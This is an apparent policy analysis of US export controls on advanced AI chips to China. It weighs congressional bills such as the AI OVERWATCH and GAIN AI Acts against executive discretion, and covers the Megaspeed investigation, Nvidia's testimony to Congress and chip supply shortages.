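Some opponents of binding chip limits want American companies to sell more chips abroad, including to China. Others accept limits but want BIS to set them, so that it can change them quickly. In September 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the government should let his company "compete" in the Chinese market, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025). Kessler, the head of BIS, argued for flexibility when the agency eased its H200 policy, saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to MeriTalk. BIS still presumes that it will refuse Blackwell licenses for China.

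Sacks wanted Washington to ease controls. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that he also opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would take some export decisions away from the president.

Support for executive discretion can conflict with support for easier exports, because a president can use that discretion to tighten controls. Biden did so in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia complained that his administration had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’* reported. Yet Nvidia wants Congress to stay out of export policy, so it seems to have cared more about how much it could sell than about who decided. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected more narrowly to the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act, citing the bills' reach,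 their paperwork and whether companies could comply.

### Rules that keep up with the technology

The best evidence for executive discretion is how slowly Congress has moved on rented chips. Jackson introduced the first bill on the subject in July 2023, and by early December 2026 neither his bill nor Lawler's had become law. In November 2026, BIS issued its rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS also took only a year to extend its controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits.

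BIS can also judge each buyer separately, which a statutory ban does not allow, and it can drop a limit that stops being useful. Suppose a Chinese company began mass-producing a chip as good as the B200 in mid-2027. Blocking B200 sales to China would then cost Nvidia revenue without denying China much. But if Congress had enacted the 24-month version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in late December 2026, BIS would have to keep blocking those sales until at least December 2028.

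Supporters of the bill can reply that the wait applies only to loosening the limits, not to tightening them. They can add that if BIS approves a sale a year too late, it costs Nvidia a year of revenue, whereas chips approved a year too early may run in China for five years, and no later rule can bring them back.

I find this reply persuasive as long as Chinese customers would still buy American chips after a delay.

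 If they spent that year moving their software to Huawei's chips, the lost sales might be permanent too.

### Export permission as something to trade

A president who can allow or refuse chip sales has something to offer other governments. China has its own export controls, notably on rare earth metals that American manufacturers need, and chips are among the few American goods that it cannot easily replace. Trump has treated chip sales as a subject for negotiation. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that he discussed Chinese chip purchases with President Xi Jinping at their October 2025 summit, but not purchases of Blackwell chips. Less than two months later, he announced in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* that he had told Xi he would allow H200 sales.

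The H200 decision does not support this argument well. In return for allowing the sales, Trump announced a 25% payment to the United States rather than a concession from Beijing. China then restricted imports of the chip, so either it did not value the permission highly or it was holding out for something better. A legal ban can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that Congress will not allow the sale. Meeks, Ricketts and Coons wanted to remove the power to trade chips away.

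Bargaining has a better record outside China. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of a deal for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The Biden administration took part in the talks and had leverage because G42 needed American chips. The main restrictions in the AI OVERWATCH Act would not affect this kind of bargaining, because they apply only to buyers tied to countries of concern.

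### Foreign revenue and American standards

An advanced chip costs billions of dollars to design, and each sale helps pay for the next design. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If Nvidia cannot earn that money, its Chinese competitors can, and they will spend some of it on research.

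The actual revenue has been small so far. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of that fiscal year, and told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips its licenses covered. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, before the company stopped shipping. An American ban would therefore have cost Nvidia little in the summer of 2026, but it could cost far more if Beijing opened the market.

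The argument about standards concerns the longer term. Most AI developers write software that relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Chinese developers have less reason to switch while they can buy Nvidia chips. If they can't, they have to make Huawei's software work, and Huawei gains customers, revenue and bug reports. It can then sell a cheaper and better-tested product in Southeast Asia or the Gulf. In his statement to House investigators on December 1, 2026, Huang warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, and that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G".

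The 5G comparison only partly fits. Huawei used its large home market to become a leading supplier of mobile networks abroad, and Washington later had to press its allies to remove the equipment. But no American company sold a full range of competing 5G equipment, whereas American companies lead in AI chips. Beijing can also protect Huawei's home market by restricting imports, as it did with the H200, so allowing American companies to sell there does not guarantee that Huawei will face competition.

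The argument also depends on the customer. Akin summarizes Sacks as urging broader sales "especially to allies". Selling Nvidia chips to a data center in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia keeps Huawei's chips out of it without adding to China's computing power. Selling to China itself might also slow Huawei, but the chips would help Chinese companies train and run AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting these sales because it competes with Chinese AI developers, and Nvidia has one in allowing them.

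Huang has also played down the military risk. At the Senate hearing on December 3, he defended the argument in Nvidia's license applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A military would plausibly avoid relying on a supplier that its main rival can cut off, but it can use a chip without depending on it, for example to train a model that it later runs on Chinese hardware. In Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, Mast calls these chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and describes Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

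### The trusted US person exemption

Some of the bills that restrict sales to China would also loosen controls elsewhere. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Mast introduced it, would let a "trusted United States person" send advanced chips to its own facilities in most countries without individual licenses. An American cloud company building a data center in the United Arab Emirates could then skip a review that can take 90 days or more and end in a refusal.

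Tom's Hardware correctly describes the exemption as a way to sell AI computing to allies while Americans keep physical control of the chips, but it wrongly reports that companies can now sell high-end chips without restriction everywhere except countries of concern. Since late 2023, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and the exemption would lift that requirement.

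The text published by the U.S. Congress would waive two sections of BIS's regulations. Section 742.6 contains the main license requirement, which depends on the destination, and section 744.23 covers certain uses, such as supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Other rules would still apply, so a trusted company could not use the exemption to supply a business on the Entity List.

A shipment would be exempt only if the chips were going to a country that is not a country of concern and, once in operation, remained under the ownership and control of the trusted company or its subsidiaries. Because the ownership condition applies only "once in operation," a server maker in Taiwan could own the chips until it delivered them. Selling them to a local partner afterward would end the exemption.

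BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the standards for becoming a trusted company. The bill fixes some of them in advance:

- **Security:** The company must have reasonable protections for its buildings, networks and remote access, and procedures for repairing and disposing of chips.
- **Computing power at home:** It may not transfer or install a majority of its total processing performance outside the United States.
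- **Ownership:** No more than 10% of it may belong to an entity that resides, is domiciled or does most of its business in a country of concern.
- **Annual checks:** It must complete an audit or attestation each year covering the other three requirements.

BIS would also have to include a preference for chips and components from factories that help revive American chip manufacturing, but the annual checks would not cover this preference.

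The majority-at-home rule counts computing power, not chips. Suppose a company has 40,000 B200s in Texas and 60,000 H200s in Malaysia. Using the TPP figures for each chip:

Texas: 40,000 × 36,000 = 1.44 billion

Malaysia: 60,000 × 15,832 = 0.95 billion

The company has 60% of its chips but only 40% of its computing power abroad, so it qualifies. Once it reached 50%, it would have to add as much computing power at home as it added overseas. The rule would have little effect on the largest American cloud companies if most of their capacity is already in the United States, but it could exclude a smaller company that builds mainly abroad, where electricity or land is cheaper. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had a similar condition for American companies that wanted its broadest authorization, so Mast's bill revives part of a rule that the Trump administration abandoned.

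The ownership cap is less clear. It could limit investors from countries of concern to 10% in total or to 10% each. If the limit is 10% each, three Chinese investors could own 8% apiece, or 24% in total. The cap also does not apply to investors from other countries, so a Gulf sovereign wealth fund could own a large share of a trusted company.

Two other gaps matter more. The bill lists only six countries of concern, while BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries is much longer. Myanmar is only on BIS's list, so the exemption would lift the two license requirements for a trusted company's data center there. Few companies would want to build one, but there is no reason for the exemption to allow it.

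The more practical problem is that a company could lease chips in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer while still owning and controlling them. The security standards must guard against "illicit" access, which does not include a lawful lease. Mast introduced the bill 11 months before BIS issued its rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies, and the exemption would override any part of that rule that BIS wrote into either of the two waived sections. Congress could prevent this by adding a condition about Chinese tenants.

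The exemption would also reduce the government's leverage. If Microsoft could send chips to Abu Dhabi without a license, Washington could no longer hold up the shipment until the Emirates agreed to better security or fewer ties with Huawei. The government would still have that leverage over Emirati companies that wanted to own chips themselves. The bill directs BIS to consider extending the exemption to allies but does not require the extension.

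### Narrower exemptions in other bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) has a similar exemption for an "approved United States person". It has the same 10% cap and annual checks, and adds a requirement for "robust know your customer standards", which might reveal a Chinese tenant behind an intermediary. It does not require a company to keep most of its computing power in the United States. But the exemption waives only the license requirement that the bill itself creates. On a literal reading, an approved company would still need a license under section 742.6, so the exemption would not make exports easier unless BIS also changed its rules. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the bill's official purpose includes making such transfers efficient.

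The standalone versions of the GAIN AI Act also exempt trusted companies. The earlier amendments only exempted close allies from a new license requirement, so the exemption did not loosen any existing control.

| | AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | RESTRICT Act | GAIN AI Act (standalone bills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License requirements waived | Sections 742.6 and 744.23 | Only the bill's own | Section 742.6 in the House bill, 742.4 in the Senate bill |
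| Destinations excluded | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela | Arms-embargoed countries, Hong Kong and Macau | BIS groups D:5 and E, Hong Kong and Macau |
| Computing power kept in the United States | At least half | No minimum | At least half |
| Ownership from countries of concern | 10% cap | 10% cap | 10% cap |
| Annual audit or attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The executive branch has loosened controls much further without any of these bills. In May 2025 BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules*. It stopped enforcing the rule and later approved sales of the H20 and the H200. Companies that want wider sales therefore need Congress mainly to make a relaxation last. A future president could tighten BIS's regulations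 in a few days but could not repeal a statutory exemption for trusted companies. This weakens any claim that export rules should always stay flexible, because companies that benefit from the exemption would want it to be hard to change.

### Nvidia's retreat in late 2026

By November 2026, the immediate question was whether Congress would put chip limits in the annual defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued against it in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), calling for a bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

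The procedural case for a clean bill is reasonable. A member who supports military pay but opposes a chip ban cannot vote on the two separately in the final text, and negotiators can change the details in private. However, Congress passed ECRA itself as part of a defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act also received scrutiny from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which debated and rewrote it before approving it 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call.

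Six days after Tiahrt, Scissors and Wong (2026) took the opposite side in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. They argued that Washington could not credibly claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

On November 30 Nvidia softened its position, expressing "confidence in Congress, working with the Administration" to set limits, including on which chips companies may export to countries of concern and how many. It also supported a law authorizing BIS's new rules on remote access. Two months earlier, the company had been lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions.

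Nvidia's concession was limited. It did not endorse the AI OVERWATCH Act or any particular threshold. It wanted the limits to adapt as technology advances, which could mean a statute with limits that BIS can easily revise. A law that only authorized the remote access rules would also leave BIS free to soften them later. Nvidia said it had "always supported" giving American and allied customers first access to its chips, which is hard to reconcile with its lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

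Huang soon changed his argument. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared Huang's statement to the House on December 1 with the one he gave the Senate on December 3. In the second, Huang dropped his warnings about Huawei and 5G and admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics".

Huang still made the case for wider sales, telling senators that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Both principles are compatible with selling older chips to China and with a law that bans selling it the newest ones. He left the choice to the government, and Nvidia would follow its policy "whatever the policy outcome".

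Huang had good reason to be conciliatory. The Justice Department was investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed. He had resigned in mid-November after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He returned after Trump intervened, and he denies giving her sensitive information. These events damaged his credibility as an advocate, but they don't affect whether export controls help Huawei.

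They do bear on how far the government can rely on companies to police their own sales. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That is an argument for stricter supervision, which BIS could provide under its existing powers. Warren went further and wanted to know "why our government let him do that". If the government is part of the problem, giving BIS more discretion will not solve it.

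## The case for congressional review of export licenses

Some lawmakers want Congress to see proposed chip sales to China before BIS approves them and to have the power to block them, regardless of what export limits are in place. The idea can appeal to people who disagree about exports, since a senator who favors selling H200s to China may still want to know which companies are getting them.

FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the bill would extend the process Congress has used to review arms sales since 1976 to AI chips. Under that process, the president must notify Congress of a proposed arms sale above a certain value, which for most countries starts at $14 million for major military equipment. The government must then wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies, before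 completing the sale, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to block it.

Before sending Congress formal notice of an arms sale, the State Department shows the planned sale to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees and usually waits if one of them objects. This informal step often matters more than the formal notice. These holds depend on custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration overrode Meeks's hold on arms for Israel. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies only the formal stage. A similar custom might develop for chips, because Commerce needs these committees' goodwill on other matters.

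### What BIS would have to send

The original House bill, H.R. 6875, as published by the U.S. Congress, applies to every license for a covered chip going to a covered buyer. At least 30 days before approving one, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a copy of the application, with:

- the number of chips and their technical specifications
- the final recipient or user
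- every condition on the license
- three certifications, and the analysis behind each
- an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips

The first certification concerns military use. BIS would have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure the user has not supported, does not support and will not support, even indirectly, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. If the country's laws require companies to help its security services, as China's do, BIS would also have to explain how the license conditions address those laws.

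BIS probably could not honestly certify this for Tencent or Alibaba, because both are on the Pentagon's list. A large cloud company also cannot know that none of its customers works for the police. A carmaker training driving software would be easier to certify. An administration determined to approve a sale could stress the word "mechanisms" and say that audits and a written promise were enough.

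BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans, including that there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet "the entirety of the demand" of US buyers. The GAIN AI Act's test was based on overdue orders, but this one covers all demand and specifies no price, so a single American startup that wanted memory and couldn't get it might be enough to prevent certification.

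The last and strangest certification would require BIS to state that the license will not harm the US advantage over the buyer's country in "total nationally-installed processing power". Suppose American data centers had computing power equal to 10 million H200s and Chinese data centers had the equivalent of 1 million. Selling 100,000 H200s to a data center in China would cut the gap from 9 million to 8.9 million, and the ratio from 10:1 to about 9.1:1.

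Under a literal reading, every sale to a data center in China fails the test. BIS might answer that American capacity is growing so fast that the lead will widen anyway, but the bill refers to the effect of the license, not the trend. A sale to Alibaba's data center in Malaysia might pass because the chips would not be installed in China, although Alibaba could use them for the same work.

The review is stricter than its supporters usually suggest when they present it as a way for Congress to look at sales, because an official who took the certifications seriously could approve very few. Treating them as a formality would carry little legal risk, since ECRA exempts licensing decisions from most ordinary court review, but the committees would have the underlying analysis and could compare it with the certification.

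Committees might also get a second opinion, because the technical assessment must include an "alternative assessment" by the director of national intelligence, "if applicable". The bill doesn't define when one is applicable, but presumably it is when the intelligence agencies disagree with Commerce. This could be the most useful part of the file, because officials who want to approve a sale would write most of the rest. Congress could make it more dependable by requiring the director to write one every time.

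The Senate version keeps the certifications and the 30-day notice, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026). Because that version requires BIS to refuse licenses for the most capable chips, the review would mainly concern chips like the H200. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill as codifying the controls in the administration's H200 rule, but the congressional review is not in that rule, which requires exporters to certify to BIS and does not require anyone to notify Congress.

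### The path for a disapproval vote

BIS would have to wait 30 days after the committees receive the file before issuing the license, and could not issue it if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale in that time. Most resolutions never leave committee or wait indefinitely for floor time, so the bill uses the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales.

Under those rules, if the committee has not acted within ten days, any senator who supports the resolution can move to take it away from the committee. The Senate allows no amendments and limits debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster and 51 votes are enough to pass the resolution. A single senator could use this process to force a public vote on, for example, the sale of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

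The House has no equivalent. H.R. 6875 gives a resolution priority on the floor only after the committee has reported it, so a chair who favored a sale could decline to schedule a vote. The 30 days also keep running during a recess, so BIS could send a controversial application in early August, when most members are at home. Even a resolution that passed both chambers would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which makes it doubtful that one could stop a sale the president wanted.

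H.R. 6875 is tougher than the law on arms sales in one respect, because it has no emergency exception. A president can skip the waiting period for an arms sale by declaring an emergency, as Trump did in 2019 for about $8 billion of weapons, mostly for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### What review would cost

A 30-day wait would lengthen the ordinary 90-day review by about a third. Nvidia could accept that delay on an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the bill sets no minimum value. A Chinese university that wanted eight chips would need the same certifications as Tencent, and two committees would receive the same kind of file for each. The extra applications that BIS expected under its H200 policy would come to roughly two a week. Committee staff could read that many, but probably not very carefully. A threshold like the one for arms sales would let them concentrate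 on the big orders, but buyers might split orders to stay under it.

Exporters also have reason to worry about leaks, because a leaked file would show competitors what Nvidia was selling and to whom. The new section would be part of ECRA, so the act's confidentiality rule would presumably protect the files. The drawback for supporters of review is that the public, which can read about proposed arms sales, might never hear about a chip sale unless a committee decided to publish the details.

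Review could also backfire on opponents of a sale. If Congress received a file and did nothing for 30 days, as it would with most files, the administration could say that Congress had seen and accepted the sale.

### What Congress can already see

ECRA keeps license applications confidential unless Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. A committee that uses its right to demand these records can publish them only if its full membership decides that withholding them would be against the national interest.

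These powers have produced disclosures. In February 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved 192 licenses, worth more than $23 billion, for blacklisted Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022. The committee's longer review of BIS ended with a complaint that Commerce dominated licensing disputes, as it still does.

Letters from members of Congress have achieved less. Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2025 to object to the return of H20 sales, but BIS approved them the next month. In December, Warren and Meeks pressed Commerce to disclose its decisions on H200 licenses, but BIS kept approving sales without publishing its decisions. Mast disclosed the totals in November 2026, more than five months after the last approvals they covered.

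Hearings can also fail to bring out an important figure. When Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal", he was describing deliveries and may have been right, but BIS had by then approved the export of far more chips. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the committee would already have received every one of those license applications. The best practical argument for automatic review is that the committee would get such information without having to know to ask for it.

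The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* became law on August 19, 2025. It requires Commerce to report annually to the same two committees, if Congress provides the money, with the first report due within a year. For each license application, the report must give the applicant, the item, the user and its location, the estimated value, the date and the decision. It must also list the results of end-use checks, in which officials verify who is using a product and how.

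The law would have shown Congress little about the main disputes over chips. It covers only businesses that are located in arms-embargoed countries and appear on the Entity List or BIS's list of military users. The Pentagon's list does not count, so Commerce would not have to report sales to Tencent or Alibaba unless BIS had listed those companies itself. Nor would it have to report sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, which is not under an arms embargo. Commerce must leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation, and only the aggregate statistics can be public. An annual report also arrives too late to influence a sale.

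The Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would also require reports to Congress from the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that handles export reviews, according to *Traders Union's Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. The article says this office reviews chip licenses through the End-User Review Committee, but that committee decides which companies go on the Entity List, and the Operating Committee handles disputed licenses. The provision's wording matters because a report limited to the Entity List would not cover H200 approvals, although it would have been very useful in the case of Megaspeed.

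### Megaspeed and the 17-month delay

Megaspeed is a Singapore data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect that it diverted some of them to China, but the company denies wrongdoing. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

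BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection. *Bot Mutiny's Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List (2026)* quotes the rule, which cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The rule does not find that any diversion took place.

By then the delay had become a political problem for Lutnick. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) cites an Axios report of a growing belief within the administration that Lutnick was holding up action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed on the listing, but Commerce "has the pen".

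Under BIS's regulations, the End-User Review Committee adds companies by majority vote, so State, Defense and Treasury could apparently have outvoted Commerce. Either nobody forced a vote or BIS did not act on the result. The reason may have been innocent, since prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alarm a company they are investigating, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents arrived at its door.

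Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in the meantime. The joint statement dates this to June 2025, but Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators that he ordered a block in October. He also said that Nvidia had blocked other companies in Alice Huang's network since November 2026, but that it might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. An Entity List designation would have bound those server makers even if Nvidia had not told them.

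The Megaspeed case supports closer oversight of BIS but provides little support for the 30-day review. Until November 2026, BIS generally did not require a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore unless the buyer had a Chinese headquarters or parent. If Megaspeed presented itself as a Singaporean company, there was no application for Congress to review. A report on proposed Entity List additions, including which departments supported them, would have given Congress much more information.

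### What Nvidia's executives told the House

On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang answered questions under oath from the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China. His relationship with Alice Huang raised the possibility that Nvidia had approached the government for personal reasons. According to the Republican majority's summary, *House Foreign Affairs Committee's Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview (2026)*, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of smuggling, but he no longer denied that it occurred. He repeatedly referred investigators to Teter, who was responsible for export compliance.

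Teter was interviewed the next day. *House Foreign Affairs Committee's Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview (2026)* reports that in 2025 he learned of a meeting where Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and other executives had discussed Singapore's investigation. He understood that his colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials on the case. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. When investigators asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

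Commerce describes Kessler's role differently. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) cites an official who said that Kessler had not explicitly authorized Nvidia to contact the investigators, and had told them to proceed "strictly by the book". The two accounts may be compatible, because Kessler could have pointed a lawyer to the right office without telling that office to help. In a letter of November 19, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove had already asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the case and whether he had personally discussed Megaspeed with the company.

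Teter's account of the H200 licenses matters more for the review proposal. He said that around early 2026 Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. He combined their positions and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several government agencies.

The committee says in its heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but the summary does not report whether the government accepted any of the edits. Officials have good reason to ask an exporter whether a condition is workable. It is much harder to justify letting the buyers comment, through the exporter, on safeguards meant to restrain them.

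Teter also confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which press reports have described as possible smuggling fronts. He questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, but the H200 rule depends on knowing who will use the chips.

Under current law, Chinese buyers can comment on draft license conditions that BIS has no duty to show Congress. The 30-day review would address this by requiring BIS to send Congress every condition and explain how each one would keep the chips from military use. A committee could then ask who had proposed changes.

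Moolenaar and Mast released the transcript of Jensen Huang's interview on December 4. They accused him of "willful blindness" and called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

### The Senate hearing and the Lutnick subpoena

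On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the only witness, in public. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott, the chairman, promised to establish "who knew what and when they knew it" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, raised Teter's testimony about the draft conditions. Lotz and Pantazi report that Scott and Warren were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

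Lutnick's absence made the administration's part in the affair harder to examine. He had agreed to appear but then backed out, so Scott raised the possibility of a subpoena (Associated Press, *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance*, 2026). After negotiations involving the White House, Lutnick agreed on December 2 to testify on December 17.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted more than a promise, and at his urging the committee voted during the hearing to let Scott subpoena Lutnick without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear. Nobody audibly objected. Committees rarely prepare to compel testimony from a cabinet member of their majority's own party.

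Senators are likely to ask Lutnick about the delay over Megaspeed. Axios reported that a highly classified memo warning about a relationship of Jensen Huang's had reached Lutnick, and senators may also ask how Commerce weighed that warning while it was approving chip sales to China. The administration has so far defended itself by citing its enforcement record. The joint statement credits Lutnick's department with the Megaspeed investigation and says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia but are treating it as a witness rather than the focus of their cases, according to *EconoTimes' Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee (2026)*.

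A subpoena would pressure Lutnick but might not produce answers, because he could appear and decline to discuss an open criminal investigation or advice to the president. If he defied the subpoena, the Senate could vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is running the Megaspeed case, would decide whether to prosecute him. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their committees would have less reason to accommodate him.

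## Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

The GAIN AI Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act's supply certification and BIS's own H200 rule are all based on the assumption that a chip sold to China can take one from an American buyer. That is true only if Americans are waiting for chips, chips for China use inputs that the Americans' chips also need, and stopping sales to China would get those inputs to Americans sooner. By late 2026 there was good evidence of a shortage and fair evidence of shared inputs. But Nvidia had sold so little to China that stopping the sales would have shortened the wait only slightly.

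### Are American buyers waiting?

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said he saw "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. CSIS used his remark to argue that there was no shortage. In September, Nvidia said it could fill every order for its H100 and H200 without delay, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out* (2025). But in November, Nvidia (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

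All of these statements could be true. Cloud chips are "sold out" when cloud companies have rented out every chip they own, but a new order for chips could still arrive on time. Nvidia could also have had plenty of H200s while Blackwell chips were scarce. Huang's "Everything's sold out", which supporters of the GAIN AI Act often quote, is ambiguous in the same way.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress forecast that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100%. So for every $100 of sales in fiscal 2027, customers wanted $200 the next year and Nvidia expected to deliver $170, leaving 15% of demand unmet. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028. Kerravala (2026) reported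 in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company raised its growth forecast to 75% in November. That would cut the unmet share to 12.5% if demand had not changed.

Customers tend to exaggerate their needs when they expect rationing, so the true gap may be smaller. Rents are harder to exaggerate because customers actually pay them. In a Chinese translation of the November call on the financial site East Money, 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), Kress reported that some customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the H200's generation, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch.

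These figures cover customers worldwide, and Nvidia did not say how long American customers were waiting. A forecast is also not the same as an order. The standalone GAIN AI bills define a backlog so narrowly that a chipmaker could be short of supply for years and still argue that it had no backlog.

### Do chips for China use the same inputs?

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, called CoWoS. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) names all three as possible bottlenecks for the H200 and argues that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers". It adds that Nvidia might raise prices enough to cover the government's 25% charge. American buyers could then pay more even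 if they received every chip they ordered.

The H200 competes for manufacturing inputs more directly with Blackwell chips than with Vera Rubin, the generation that Nvidia began shipping in August 2026. Blackwell uses the same family of TSMC wafers as the H200 and the same type of memory, HBM3E, while Rubin has a processor made on a newer process and uses newer memory, HBM4. The overlap with Blackwell still matters because Rubin brought in just under $20 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October, and Blackwell probably accounted for most of the rest.

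The most direct evidence of a tradeoff comes from March 2026. On March 5 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin (The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output*). The story relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Twelve days later, Huang said that Nvidia was "restarting our manufacturing" of the H200 for Chinese customers, and that the outlook had changed in the past couple of weeks (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026)). His remark confirms that production had stopped, but it doesn't show where the capacity went. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different wafers, so Nvidia may have moved packaging capacity, or production lines that TSMC could convert.

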